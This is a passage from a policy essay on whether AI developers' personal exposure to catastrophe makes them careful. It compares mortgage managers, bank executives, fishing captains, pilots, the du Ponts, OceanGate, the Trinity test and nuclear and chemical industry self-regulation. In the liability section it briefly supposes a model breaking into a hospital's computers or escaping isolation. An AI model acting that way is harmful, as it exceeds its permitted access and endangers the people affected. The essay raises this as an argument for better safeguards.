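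Managers who sold mortgage securities did about six percentage points worse with their own homes than managers who bought the securities. We would expect the sellers to be the most likely to know that the securities were bad.

The study has several weaknesses. The average income that managers reported when buying homes rose by 37 percent between the early 2000s and the boom, compared with 16 percent for the analysts, and people tend to buy houses as they get richer. Cheng and colleagues couldn't see the managers' other investments, so some managers may have bet against housing elsewhere, although this was difficult and expensive. The averages could also hide a minority who knew about the housing bubble.

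The study's most serious weakness is that the managers weren't subprime borrowers, the people with poor credit whose loans went bad first. Lawsuits later uncovered emails in which people who created mortgage securities called them garbage. Someone could call a bundle of subprime loans garbage and still think their own house in Connecticut was a safe investment. The study is therefore good evidence that the typical manager didn't expect a general housing crash, but poor evidence that managers thought they were selling a sound product.

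An early draft of *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble* (Cheng, Raina and Xiong, 2012) compared the managers with real estate lawyers, who did better with their own homes. This would suggest that well-informed outsiders saw the market more clearly than the people who worked in it, but the comparison deserves little weight because the published article leaves it out.

### What the same test could show about AI developers

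This study is the closest model for studying AI developers' private lives because its method offers a fair comparison instead of anecdotes about bunkers. It examines decisions managers made with their own money, away from their employers' incentives, and defines what a believer would do before checking what the managers did.

Its sample is also large enough to distinguish a group that expected a crash from one that didn't. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 4 in 100 owners who expected a crash would still buy another home in a given year, compared with 12 in 100 who didn't expect one. We learn almost nothing from a single manager who doesn't buy, because nearly everyone in both groups doesn't buy. But among 300 owners, we would expect 12 purchases if they all foresaw the crash and 36 if none did, and a difference that large is very unlikely to arise by chance.

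Property records are public, so researchers could repeat the study with AI employees and engineers at other technology companies without the companies' help. The results would be harder to interpret, because a banker who foresaw the housing crash could avoid losing money by not buying a house, while someone who expects AI to kill everyone loses nothing extra by buying one. The test could show whether AI employees expect a local slump or the failure of their company, but it would reveal much less about whether they expect extinction.

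The question would also be different for AI developers, whom critics suspect of being more confident in private than they sound in public. Critics suspected bankers of hiding their fears, but the managers turned out to be about as confident in private as their industry was in public.

This weakens the case for relying on shared exposure to make people careful. These managers were close to the mortgage market, had much of their own wealth in housing and had strong reasons to judge the market correctly. Most still got it wrong, and because they didn't see the danger, their exposure to it couldn't make them careful. Cheng and colleagues add that badly designed pay can distort what people believe, so someone can sincerely hold a mistaken belief that their pay encouraged. An AI developer who acknowledges a 25 percent risk is more alert than these managers were, but could still be far too confident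 about a particular model or safeguard.

### Did chiefs with more at stake run safer banks?

In *Bank CEO Incentives and the Credit Crisis*, Fahlenbrach and Stulz (2010) studied the chief executives who ran the banks, rather than mid-level managers. Their sample was 98 large American financial firms, 95 of which had complete data on the chief executive's pay and shares at the end of 2006. The median chief executive held stock and options worth $35.6 million, about eight times a year's pay. If owning shares makes people careful, the banks whose chief executives had the most at stake should have come through the crisis best.

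Banks whose chief executives had more money tied to the share price did not do better in the financial crisis. Fahlenbrach and Stulz measured how much each chief would gain from a 1 percent rise in the bank's share price, and compared this with the bank's stock return from July 2007 to December 2008. After they allowed for the bank's size, its recent returns and how highly investors valued it, a one-standard-deviation increase in the chief's stake, which made it about 4.7 times as large, went with a return 9.6 percentage points lower. The pattern remained when they left out the investment banks, so the failures on Wall Street don't explain it.

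The safer conclusion is that larger stakes didn't visibly help, not that they made chiefs reckless. Nobody assigned the shares at random, and a bold chief might both collect more shares and take more risks. The result also depends on the measure. When Fahlenbrach and Stulz used the percentage of the bank that the chief owned, rather than the stake's value in dollars, they mostly found no significant relationship. The two measures ought to give similar answers, because the dollar stake is just that percentage multiplied by the bank's value, which they had already allowed for.

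The chiefs also lost an average of $31.5 million on their shares, although the median loss was only about $5 million. More than three-quarters reported selling no shares during the crisis, and Fahlenbrach and Stulz found no case of a chief hedging against a fall in the price with a financial contract. Chiefs who saw a crash coming would have sold or hedged. Like the home purchases, this suggests that they were sincerely mistaken.

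### The money they had already taken out

Bebchuk, Cohen and Spamann (2009), in *The Wages of Failure*, object that it is not enough to count the losses at the end. They added up what the top five executives at each of the investment banks Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers received, excluding salaries, between 2000 and 2008. Lehman went bankrupt in September 2008, six months after Bear Stearns had sold itself cheaply to JPMorgan.

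| Top five executives, 2000–2008 | Bear Stearns | Lehman Brothers |
|---|---|---|
| Cash bonuses | $327 million | $164 million |
| Share sales | $1,106 million | $850 million |
| Value of shares left after the collapse | $29 million | $0 |
| Value of holdings at the start | −$798 million | −$601 million |
| Net gain | $664 million | $413 million |

Lehman's chief executive, Richard Fuld, held shares worth $931 million at their peak, which became worthless. But he had already received about $523 million from bonuses and share sales. Shareholders who bought in 2000 and held on lost most of their money. Neither bank made its executives return any bonuses.

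Bebchuk and colleagues studied two banks that failed, with no surviving banks for comparison, so their case study can't show that this kind of pay causes failure. They accept that they haven't shown that pay changed any decision, and that the executives didn't foresee the collapse, since the executives kept many shares they were free to sell. But they argue that the executives had an incentive to take too much risk, whether or not they acted on it.

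The two studies are compatible because they cover different questions and periods. Fahlenbrach and Stulz start at the end of 2006, when the executives had a fortune to lose, and show that the crash surprised them. Bebchuk and colleagues start in 2000 and show that the same executives had been collecting cash for years from profits that later disappeared.

Bad incentives and honest mistakes can exist together. Suppose a risky strategy earns an executive an extra $10 million in cash each year, but a collapse would destroy $60 million of their shares. The executive gains on average if the chance of collapse is below one in six each year (10 ÷ 60). If the bank could also take back five years of the extra cash, that threshold would fall to one in eleven (10 ÷ 110). Better pay rules like this would restrain an executive who knows the odds, but one who mistakenly thinks the chance is one in a hundred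 would continue under either contract.

Anthropic's founders are in a similar position to Fuld before the crash. Each has sold about $280 million of shares and kept far more.

### Making bankers pay more than they invested

More shares give an owner more to gain as well as more to lose. Suppose a gamble will either raise a bank's share price by 10 percent or make the shares worthless. Someone who owns $1 million of shares could gain $100,000 or lose $1 million, so the gamble makes money on average if the chance of failure is below 9.1 percent. The limit is the same for someone who owns $100 million, unless having so much at stake makes them more nervous. This may be one reason Fahlenbrach and Stulz found no benefit from larger stakes.

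Liability, by contrast, adds only to the loss. From the 1860s to the 1930s, shareholders of American national banks had double liability. If a bank failed, they lost their investment and could also have to pay up to the face value of their shares to cover its debts. If the face value equals the market value, the owner of $1 million of shares can lose $2 million, and the limit for the same gamble falls from 9.1 to 4.8 percent.

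It is harder to show that liability makes bankers careful. The rules for state-chartered banks differed between states, so the obvious method is to compare banks in states with and without double liability. But that comparison would be misleading if a state adopted double liability because its banks were already in trouble, or because its voters and bankers were unusually cautious.

*For Richer, for Poorer* (Koudijs, Salisbury and Sran, 2021) finds a better comparison in the marriages of New England bankers. Traditionally, much of a wife's property passed to her husband when they married, and his creditors could seize it. During the nineteenth century, states passed laws that let married women keep their own property. If a banker married after such a law, his creditors couldn't seize part of the household's wealth. Bankers who had married earlier didn't get the same protection.

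Imagine two bankers in the same town who each have $20,000 and a wife who brought another $20,000 to the marriage. The one who married before the law could lose all $40,000 if his bank failed, while the one who married after it could lose only his own $20,000. If a risky loan would earn either of them $5,000, the first should make it only if the chance of ruin is below 11 percent (5 ÷ 45), but the second should accept a chance of up to 20 percent (5 ÷ 25).

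Koudijs and colleagues compared banks run by these two kinds of manager between 1867 and 1880, which included the long depression of 1873 to 1878. Banks whose managers had married after a law passed borrowed more relative to their capital and made more risky and fraudulent loans. They were also slower to admit losses, and they lost more capital and deposits in the depression.

This study is much closer to an experiment than the other studies of banks, because a banker's wedding date affected their liability for reasons that had little to do with banking. Two managers could work under the same banking laws and in the same economy but differ in how much they personally stood to lose. Protected bankers also don't seem to have joined noticeably larger or more indebted banks, so it is less likely that already risky banks tended to hire them.

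The main weakness is that men who married later were probably younger on average, and young bankers may take more risks anyway. But the effects were strongest among the bankers whose liability had fallen most. Youth alone wouldn't explain that, because a young man whose wife had little property gained hardly any protection from the law.

New England bankers with more to lose were quicker to admit losses than protected bankers, whereas in 2008 people with fortunes at stake failed to see the danger. These findings need not conflict, because ordinary bad loans are easier to recognize than a nationwide crash, and a banker who could lose the family's savings has more reason to look for them. The New England result suggests that liability affects how people treat bad news as well as how much risk they accept, even though it could also tempt them to hide losses to avoid paying.

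### Could liability work for AI?

AI companies could face something like double liability, but it would have to be based on the shares' market value, because the face value of modern shares is often a fraction of a cent. Take the earlier example of a $1.5 trillion company that could gain $100 billion by releasing a model early, or cause $5 trillion of damage. Double liability would lower the highest chance of disaster its shareholders would accept from 6.25 percent to 3.2 percent (100 ÷ 3,100), much closer to the roughly 2 percent they would accept if they had to pay for all the damage. But if the damage were $50 trillion, their limit would still be 3.2 percent when it should be 0.2 percent.

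Collecting the money would be difficult. An Anthropic founder with $20 billion of shares would owe another $20 billion just as those shares became worthless. The $280 million from the share sale, before tax, would cover 1.4 percent of the debt. The New England bankers' liability was credible because creditors could seize houses and savings that kept their value when the bank failed. For AI, the money would have to come from outside the failed company. It could come from competitors, just as all American nuclear operators must contribute after a large accident at any one of them, or from executives' pay that is set aside for ten years. Bebchuk and colleagues similarly suggest that banks be able to reclaim bonuses and that bank executives wait longer before selling their shares.

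Such rules could make AI executives more careful about accidents that leave a working court, living victims and someone able to pay. The threat of ruin would not make them more careful about causing extinction, because no one would be left to enforce the rules and the executives would already face death.

Liability for smaller accidents could still reduce the risk of extinction where the same precaution prevents both. An executive who could lose a house because a model broke into a hospital's computers would have a strong reason to isolate models properly, and good isolation might also stop a far more dangerous model from escaping. But the same executive would have no new reason to pay for research on controlling AI smarter than people, because a failure there might leave no one alive to bring a lawsuit.

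## Dangerous trades whose producers shared the danger

Fear of death might make people more careful than fear of losing money. Fishing captains can drown in the storms they sail into, and pilots can die in their own crashes. These accidents leave survivors and records, so we can ask who was exposed, who made the decisions and what changed the accident rate.

### Captains who raced into storms

Commercial fishing in the United States kills workers at about 30 times the average rate for all jobs. Captains share this danger with their crews because they are on the same boat if it sinks. Most crews also earn a share of the profit instead of a wage.

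In the late 1990s, sablefish captains on the West Coast still had a strong reason to go out in bad weather. The fleet shared a single catch limit, and regulators had cut the main season to between five and ten days a year to stay within it. In an eight-day season, a captain who waited a day for a storm to pass lost an eighth of the season, and other boats caught the fish.

In 2001 each boat received the right to catch a fixed amount, and the season soon grew to seven months. Captains could still drown in a storm, but they now lost very little by waiting for it to pass.

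Lisa Pfeiffer and Trevor Gratz used this change as a natural experiment in *The effect of rights-based fisheries management on risk taking and fishing safety* (2016). They found that the average yearly rate of fishing on high-wind days fell by 79 percent after the quotas began. The rate of safety incidents that the Coast Guard reported for the fishery fell by 87 percent, according to NOAA Fisheries' *Dangerous Fishing May Be Endangered* (2016).

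A later study, Pfeiffer, Petesch and Vasan's *A Safer Catch?* (2022), found a smaller effect. It compares the sablefish boats with others that fished for the same species but didn't get the new quotas. Relative to those boats, the sablefish boats' share of trips on windy days fell by about 40 percent. A day counted as windy if the wind at the port of departure averaged more than 7.5 meters per second (17 miles per hour).

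The same study's statistical model implies that a windy day cut the odds of a boat leaving port by only 28 percent during the race, before the quotas (e^−0.331 = 0.72), compared with 71 percent afterwards (e^−1.225 = 0.29). Under the quotas, a windy day had to offer about $30,000 more in expected revenue to be as attractive as a calm one.

The results were about the same for the boats that stayed in the trade as the fleet shrank from 152 boats to 91, which suggests that the departure of reckless captains doesn't explain them. For several years before 2001, boats also raced in a short main season and then fished a small individual allowance in a "mop-up" season later in the year. The rate of windy trips was about 70 percent lower in the mop-up seasons, because boats that had raced in bad weather a few months earlier were now willing to wait for a calm day.

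Pfeiffer told NOAA that captains who have to compete for fish "can't make a rational tradeoff" about safety. That seems too harsh, because going out in the wind may have been rational for a captain who would otherwise lose much of the season's income.

The effect of quotas varied a great deal among the eight fisheries that Pfeiffer and colleagues studied:

| Fishery | Open season before and after quotas | Change in the rate of windy trips |
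|---|---|---|
| West Coast sablefish | 8 days, then 214 | Down about 40% |
| Alaska snow and tanner crab | 16 days, then 229 | Down by about half |
| Gulf of Mexico red snapper, grouper and tilefish | 99 days for red snapper, then all year | Down by about a third |
| Atlantic scallops | All year | Down about 24% |
| Alaska king crab | 4 or 5 days, then 93 | No clear change |
| Pacific whiting | 161 days, then 199 | No clear change |
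| West Coast groundfish trawl | All year | Up by more than 50% |

The exceptions mostly make sense. King crab boats still hurried to finish before the snow crab season, and many whiting boats had to leave for Alaska to catch pollock. In the groundfish fishery, two-month catch limits had already spread the work over the year. Quotas let those boats do the same work in fewer days, which left more time for other fisheries, including some without secure quotas. Quotas therefore helped most where they ended a race to fish, and could make things worse where there had been none.

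The Alaskan crab boats had no suitable comparison fleet, and the groundfish comparison is shaky because the fleets were already on different trends. Windy trips are only a proxy for deaths, but a good one, because bad weather contributed to about four in five fatal accidents on West Coast fishing vessels in the 2000s. Better equipment and training may explain part of the fall in Coast Guard incidents.

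However afraid the captains were, they couldn't end the race unless the government changed the rules, and Congress delayed this by banning new quota programs in 1996. Regulators knew the short seasons were dangerous, but the sablefish fleet didn't get an exemption from the ban until 2001.

An AI developer has even less reason to hold back than a sablefish captain did. A captain who stayed in port was at least safe from drowning, but a developer who stops is still exposed to a rival's mistake. A company that waits also gives up customers or a technical lead with no guarantee of getting them back, whereas a captain with a quota can still catch the fish later.

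### Private pilots and airline pilots

Pilots are exposed to their own mistakes whether they fly alone or with 200 passengers, yet private flying is less safe than airline travel. Sharing the danger is therefore not enough to make flying safe.

General aviation is far more dangerous than scheduled airline travel. In 2024, scheduled airlines in the United States had no fatal accidents, while general aviation had 0.721 per 100,000 flight hours, according to the National Safety Council's *Airplane Crashes*. At that rate, someone who flies 100 hours a year for 30 years has about a 2 percent chance of being in a fatal accident. The FAA's *General Aviation Safety Fact Sheet* (2025) estimates a similar rate of 0.68 for fiscal year 2024, down from 0.95 in 2019.

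Major American airlines had no fatal accidents in nine of the thirteen years from 2011 to 2023, according to Voronoi's chart of data from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). But a year without a fatal accident doesn't mean the risk is zero. In January 2025 an airliner and an Army helicopter collided near Washington, killing 67 people.

Training is one difference between airline and private pilots. An American airline pilot normally needs 1,500 hours of flying experience to qualify, and then has to pass regular tests. A private pilot can qualify after 40 hours and needs a review with an instructor only every two years.

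Airline pilots also don't make some decisions alone. A scheduled flight can't leave unless both the captain and a dispatcher on the ground agree that it is safe. The dispatcher is less exposed than the captain, since he or she won't be on board, but also isn't impatient to get home. A private pilot who badly wants to reach a family wedding may not need anyone else's agreement to take off.

The NTSB investigates both airline and general aviation accidents, but airlines are better placed to act on what it finds. An airline can retrain all its pilots after a crash, and regulators can require every other airline to do the same. General aviation has more than 214,000 aircraft, according to the pilots' association AOPA. Regulators can order their owners to replace a faulty part, but can't easily improve every owner's judgment about flying into clouds.

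The comparison doesn't show how much of the gap comes from regulation, because the two kinds of flying are very different. Airliners have several engines and can cruise above most bad weather. General aviation is mostly recreational, but it also includes flight training, firefighting and medical transport. It often uses small aircraft that take off and land more times per hour flown.

Better aircraft have also made flying much safer. Airbus' *Fatal Accidents* reports 0.04 fatal accidents per million flights in 2025 for the newest generation of airliners, about a third of the rate for the previous generation. Airbus sells these aircraft, so it has a reason to credit them, but it also credits regulation, training and safety culture.

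Airlines have a strong commercial reason to be safe, because passengers can easily choose another airline after a crash. AI companies have a similar reason to prevent failures that customers notice, but this incentive is much less useful against a danger that appears only once.

### The family beside the powder mills

The du Pont family started a gunpowder company in 1802 and was making powder on Brandywine Creek in Delaware by 1804. Their house stood on a hill above the original yard, according to Hagley Museum and Library's *The du Ponts*. According to Invention & Technology, the family owned everything in common for decades, including their homes, and many members drew no salary and took what they needed from the company's till. An explosion could therefore kill them or destroy their home and income.

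Explosions killed some of the du Ponts. Alexis du Pont, a son of the company's founder, died after one in 1857, and Lammot du Pont, a grandson, died in another at a New Jersey dynamite works in 1884.

William Hulbert du Pont's *Explosions at the Du Pont Powder Mills* gives the museum's count of 288 explosions at the Brandywine mills between 1804 and 1921, or about five every two years. They killed 228 people, nearly half of them in the five largest explosions. Very few of the dead can have been du Ponts, so although the family shared the danger, its workers suffered most of the harm.

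The family took precautions. The mills stood well apart, each with three thick stone walls and a light wooden wall facing the creek, so that a blast would go over the water, according to American Heritage. Workers used glass-covered lamps and wore boots held together with wooden pegs, because an iron nail could strike a spark, according to the Encyclopedia of Greater Philadelphia's *Gunpowder Industry*. Accounts differ on whether the horses wore hoof covers or just went without iron shoes.

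A more famous du Pont precaution is harder to verify. Safety trainers often describe a rule that no worker could enter a new or rebuilt mill until a member of "top management" had run it first. That is an odd phrase for an early nineteenth-century gunpowder maker, so someone probably reworded the rule later, and it may be company legend. Even if the du Ponts followed it, it would have exposed them mainly to faults that appeared on the first day.

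We can't tell whether living beside the mills made the du Ponts more careful. Four in five explosions killed nobody, which suggests that the walls and spacing helped. But there is no such record for similar mills whose owners lived elsewhere, and no count of hours worked, so we can't compare accident rates.

Alexis du Pont told a visiting preacher that anyone in the gunpowder business "should be ready to meet his Maker at any time". People who live with a danger may come to accept it as part of the job, which can weaken their motive to reduce it.

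The neighbors hadn't necessarily accepted the danger. An explosion in 1890 damaged dozens of workers' homes, and one in 1915 killed 30 people, including many of the youngest employees, according to Hagley Museum and Library's *Mill Explosions*. The company also drove wagons of gunpowder through crowded streets to the port, and in May 1854 an explosion devastated part of Wilmington.

### The chief executive on board

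Stockton Rush, the chief executive of OceanGate, took paying customers to the wreck of the Titanic in a submersible called the Titan. On June 18, 2023, he was piloting it when the hull imploded more than 3,300 meters down, killing him and the four others on board.

The U.S. Coast Guard's *Report of the Marine Board of Investigation* (2025) concluded that the deaths aboard the Titan were preventable. The Titan had an unusual carbon-fiber hull, and OceanGate hadn't worked out how many dives it could survive. The company relied on sensors to warn of damage but failed to analyze their data properly. Readings from the hull shifted after an incident on the 80th dive, but OceanGate kept using the Titan until it imploded on the 88th.

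The Jerusalem Post reports that the Titan's window was rated for 650 meters, but the vessel repeatedly went down to about 3,800. Rush also set the warning system's thresholds himself and opposed an audible alarm. The Coast Guard found that the hull failed first, so the window didn't cause the disaster, but the decision to use it shows how much risk Rush would accept with his own life.

He had received warnings. David Lochridge, OceanGate's director of marine operations, wrote a report in January 2018 about flaws in the carbon-fiber hull. The company fired him within days, according to WCMY, and he complained to the federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration. That case closed after he and OceanGate settled their lawsuits. OceanGate withdrew the hull in 2019 after it was damaged, and the one that later imploded was its replacement, also made of carbon fiber.

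The U.S. Coast Guard also criticized the government, because the safety agency didn't investigate Lochridge's complaint in time or coordinate properly with it. An early investigation might have made OceanGate follow the rules or give up its dives to the Titanic. The company had avoided oversight for years by intimidating critics and using allowances meant for scientific work, and nobody had registered, certified or inspected the Titan.

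Like the Titan's pilot, the pilots of other commercial submersibles risk their own lives. The Coast Guard attributes these vessels' strong safety record partly to established deep-sea protocols. The Titan operated outside those protocols, and its pilot's exposure to the danger didn't make up for their absence.

Rush's dives are strong evidence that he believed in the Titan, but they gave his passengers very little evidence about whether the hull was sound. Like the mortgage managers who bought second homes in 2005, he misjudged the danger, so his exposure to it couldn't restrain him. His presence may even have made things worse, because a customer who sees the chief executive climb aboard could easily take it as a guarantee. People who trust AI developers because "they would die too" make the same inference.

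OceanGate was also short of money, and the Coast Guard found that its leaders let the shortage and customers' expectations override the authority of the person in charge of each dive. Among other differences, the largest AI companies have far more staff and outside attention. But a company can fire a worried employee whether or not its chief executive is exposed to the danger.

### Could the first nuclear test have set fire to the sky?

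In the Trinity test in New Mexico on July 16, 1945, the Manhattan Project exploded the first atomic bomb. Some of the project's scientists had earlier wondered whether such a bomb could ignite the atmosphere and kill everyone. This danger is the nearest precedent for the risk of extinction from AI, because it would have killed the people running the test too.

The physicist Edward Teller suggested that the heat of an atomic explosion might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse and release enough energy to keep the reaction going. Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* recounts that he took this idea to his colleagues, including Hans Bethe, who headed the Manhattan Project's theoretical division. Bethe quickly judged it extremely unlikely.

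Teller and two other physicists, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin, set out the calculation in a secret report. A nuclear reaction can spread through air only if it heats new air faster than the air loses energy, mainly as radiation. Where they were unsure, they chose the more dangerous assumption, for instance by exaggerating how readily nitrogen nuclei react. They still found that the energy losses were larger than the gains at every temperature. At extreme temperatures the losses were only about 1.6 times the gains, but heating enough air that far would have taken a much larger bomb than any then under consideration.

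They concluded that it was unreasonable to expect the reaction to spread, but admitted "the absence of satisfactory experimental foundations" and called for further work.

That report dates from August 1946, more than a year after the test, although some popular accounts place it before. Konopinski and Teller seem to have written an earlier one in 1943, but it is hard to find, so outsiders can't easily judge how thorough the check was before the test.

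Arthur Compton, who ran the project's laboratory in Chicago, reportedly told the novelist Pearl Buck years later that he would have stopped the work if the chance of destroying the earth had been above about three in a million. The calculated chance was supposedly just below that. Bethe disputed this and said that the reaction was impossible, which would mean there was no risk to accept. The 1946 report partly supports him, because it compares energy gains with losses and doesn't give a probability.

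Compton's supposed limit is a useful illustration even if the story is wrong. A risk of three in a million is tiny for one person, but across the 2.3 billion people alive in 1945, hardly any of whom knew the project existed, it comes to about 6,900 expected deaths. Hubinger's estimate of the risk of human extinction from AI, over 10 percent in ten years, is more than 30,000 times that limit.

Almost all the people consulted were physicists on the project. There is no good evidence that they put the question to the country's civilian leaders, and secrecy ruled out asking the public. They had begun the work because they feared Germany would build a bomb first, but Germany had surrendered two months before the test.

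Manhattan Project scientists also joked about the danger. Enrico Fermi took bets on whether the bomb would destroy the world or only New Mexico. When James Conant, one of the project's senior administrators, saw the flash, he briefly thought the atmosphere had caught fire. So Altman's joke about the end of the world is little evidence of how seriously he takes the danger.

Some outsiders remained worried for decades. The physicist Percy Bridgman objected in 1946 that the case for running even a slight risk of such a catastrophe looked "exceedingly weak" to an outsider, though he mainly feared a public backlash against science. The radiation physicist H. C. Dudley revived the fear in 1975. Bethe replied, and Dudley accepted some of the criticism but raised new possibilities, according to Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*. In 1979, two scientists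 at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory calculated that igniting the oceans would take a bomb of 20 million megatons and 20 times as much deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, as seawater contains.

Trinity is the most encouraging of these cases because people who shared an extreme danger did stop to investigate it, but it is less encouraging about dangers they didn't share. The Army made plans to evacuate nearby residents if necessary but didn't warn them before the test, and radioactive fallout landed on ranches and farms downwind.

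AI developers also can't do an equivalent calculation. The physicists understood the main forces well enough to get a reassuring answer even under pessimistic assumptions. Nobody has a comparable theory of what a superintelligence would do, and pessimistic assumptions about AI lead to alarming conclusions.

### How much the cases can show

| Case | Who was exposed | Who decided | What changed the risk |
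|---|---|---|---|
| Sablefish boats | Captains and crews | Captains, under the government's rules | Quotas that ended the race |
| Private flying | Pilots and passengers | Mostly the pilot | Many gradual improvements |
| Airlines | Pilots, cabin crew and passengers | Pilots, airlines and regulators | Rules, training and better aircraft |
| Du Pont mills | The family, workers and neighbors | The family | Mill design limited the damage |
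| Titan | The chief executive and passengers | The chief executive | Nothing before the implosion |
| Trinity, ignition of the air | Everyone | A few scientists and officials | Nothing; a calculation found the danger wasn't real |

Most of these cases are famous because something dramatic happened, so they are a biased sample. If Rush had made 200 safe dives and retired, hardly anyone would cite him as a careful man who trusted his own work. The du Ponts are well known partly because their company survived and their old yard became a museum, while a family killed by an explosion in its first year of business would have left fewer records. If the Trinity test had ignited the atmosphere, nobody would have survived to discuss it. We therefore can't use the proportion of successes in the table as a success rate for shared exposure.

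The fishing evidence is less biased because Pfeiffer and colleagues tried to include every federally managed American fishery that had switched to quotas. They left some out for lack of data, but they didn't choose the rest based on how dramatic their accidents were, and they reported the fishery where risk-taking increased.

Even the fishing study can't measure how much shared exposure improves safety, because the captains were exposed both before and after the quotas. Comparing private and airline pilots has the same limit, since both are exposed. These comparisons show that risking your own life isn't enough to make you act safely, but people who risked only other people's lives might have behaved even worse. The evidence from New England banks suggests this, since bankers with more to lose ran safer banks.

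A better test would compare fishing boats whose owners sail on them with boats whose owners stay ashore and hire a captain. Owners ashore could profit from a trip without risking drowning, so they would have less reason to wait out a storm. Researchers would have to compare which boats left port on the same windy days, allowing for differences in the boats and in how the captains are paid.

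## Whether shared danger makes self-governance work

The sablefish captains couldn't end their race until the government changed the rules. American nuclear power companies, starting in 1979, and American chemical companies, starting in 1989, tried to become safer without waiting for new laws. Each industry acted after a disaster at one company threatened the others, and each chose self-governance, meaning safety rules that an industry sets and enforces on itself. The danger the companies shared was mainly commercial, because another accident anywhere could turn the public and the government against all of them.

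### How nuclear plants police each other

In March 1979 part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The plant contained most of the damage, but the response to the accident kept the American nuclear industry from expanding for more than three decades, according to the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill, which compared oil drilling with other dangerous industries after the 2010 blowout. One company's accident had harmed every company in the industry, and Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) was the first detailed account of how the companies responded.

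They founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) later in 1979. Jack Devanney, a blogger on nuclear power, points out that no law required this and that the plants pay for it themselves. INPO sends teams of experienced plant operators to look for problems. Around 2011, it was inspecting 104 reactors, run by 26 utilities at 66 sites, every 24 months (Oil & Gas Journal's *Spill panel seeks overhaul of safety culture, regulation*).

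Each plant gets a numerical grade, and its chief executive hears the criticism in person. The chief executives meet several times a year and must attend the meeting on the evaluations, according to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010). Michael Morris, then chairman of American Electric Power, said he always knew what was going on at his company's two nuclear units in Michigan but was less sure about two of its coal-fired units in Ohio.

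INPO can do more than embarrass people. In its first 15 years it persuaded some companies to shut plants, or delay starting them, until they had fixed particular problems. A plant's grade also affects its premiums from the industry's collective insurer (World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture*). Devanney thinks a plant that refused to join INPO could hardly get insurance.

James Ellis, who used to run INPO, lists independence from its board, its members and the regulator among the reasons it works. This overstates its independence, since its board consists entirely of nuclear executives. Ellis also lists confidentiality, which probably makes operators more willing to admit mistakes but prevents the public from checking the grades.

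INPO has the backing of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which can close a plant. INPO has twice shown the NRC its assessment of a member, and in one case the NRC then ordered a shutdown. Rees calls the NRC a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". The threat of NRC action can influence members even if INPO rarely uses it.

But the industry's own inspectors also partly replaced a stricter regulator. *Organizational factors and nuclear power plant safety* (2022) describes how, after Three Mile Island, the government considered regulating the quality of plant management. Demands for numerical proof blocked a standard, the industry resisted intrusive inspections, and in the mid-1980s the NRC deferred to INPO.

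Rees judged INPO a surprising success. Since 1979 no American power reactor has melted down, in roughly 4,700 reactor-years of operation (about 100 reactors for 47 years). If the risk had been one in 1,000 per reactor each year, the chance of no meltdowns would be under 1 percent, compared with 39 percent if the risk had been one in 5,000. So the record is good evidence against a high risk, but we can't use it to tell a low risk from a very low one.

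This evidence also can't show how much INPO contributed, because the NRC tightened its rules and plants improved their control rooms and training in the same years. And INPO has missed serious problems. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten through about six inches of steel on top of the reactor, leaving only a thin inner lining. Neither INPO nor the NRC had caught the damage.

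### Paying for a rival's accident

American reactor owners also share the cost of accidents. Under the Price-Anderson Act, the owner of a plant must buy about $500 million of private liability insurance. If damages exceed that, every reactor owner must contribute up to about $166 million per reactor, in yearly installments of about $25 million. With some 94 reactors, the insurance and contributions total about $16 billion. The owners owe nothing beyond that, and Congress would have to decide how to compensate the remaining victims.

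Devanney calls the arrangement a "suicide pact" and thinks it explains why the industry set up INPO so quickly, but he probably overstates its influence. In 1979 an owner could owe at most $5 million per reactor for an accident at another owner's plant, which was trivial compared with losing the right to run its own.

A larger pool might work better for AI. Suppose five developers each owed up to $20 billion after an accident at any one of them. If OpenAI thought a rival had a 2 percent chance each year of causing such an accident, that risk would cost OpenAI an expected $400 million a year, giving it a strong reason to demand inspections. But the pool would hold only $100 billion, enough to compensate for 10,000 deaths at $10 million each. In the largest disasters, people outside the companies would still bear almost all the losses.

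### The chemical industry's weaker promise

In December 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of Americans with an unfavorable opinion of the chemical industry rose from 40 percent in 1980 to 58 percent in 1990, and in polls most people didn't distinguish one chemical company from another. Jennifer Nash finds that trade associations impose environmental codes only in industries that people consider unsafe, untrustworthy or out of control.

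The Chemical Manufacturers Association launched its code, Responsible Care, in October 1989. Members had to adopt more than 100 management practices in areas such as accidents, pollution and emergency planning. The code required them to keep reducing waste but didn't specify by how much, so a company could arguably comply by using less paper in its offices. Each company graded its own progress and submitted the results, signed by its chief executive. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association expelled nobody for failing to comply in the code's first decade.

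Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested whether this worked in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). They gathered the reports of toxic emissions that 3,606 American chemical plants, belonging to about 1,500 companies, filed with the government between 1987 and 1996. Only 130 of the companies belonged to Responsible Care in 1990, and 160 in 1996, but they ran about a third of the plants. King and Lenox weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted for far more than a pound of rubbing alcohol. They calculated what a plant of a given size and type would normally emit and measured how far above or below that each plant was.

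The companies that joined polluted more than similar companies, and after joining they improved more slowly than non-members. The whole industry cut its weighted emissions by nearly half over the period, but members improved no faster after 1990 than before, while non-members began improving faster.

This is strong evidence that Responsible Care didn't speed up its members' progress on toxic emissions, but weaker evidence that it slowed that progress. When King and Lenox allowed for fixed differences between companies, the gap between members and non-members was no longer statistically significant. That test relies on the few companies that joined or left during the period, so it could easily miss a real effect. Members may also have reported their emissions more honestly. And the study covers routine pollution rather than accidents like Bhopal, so it could have missed improvements in how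 well members prevented accidents.

King and Lenox suggest that a code without penalties can shield careless companies. Membership makes them look like careful ones, and after an accident they can tell a court that they followed accepted practice. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, adds that the whole industry suffers when self-regulation fails, which tempts each company to leave the effort to others. Gunningham (1994), in *Policing Pollution*, had already identified similar collective action problems in the program in Australia.

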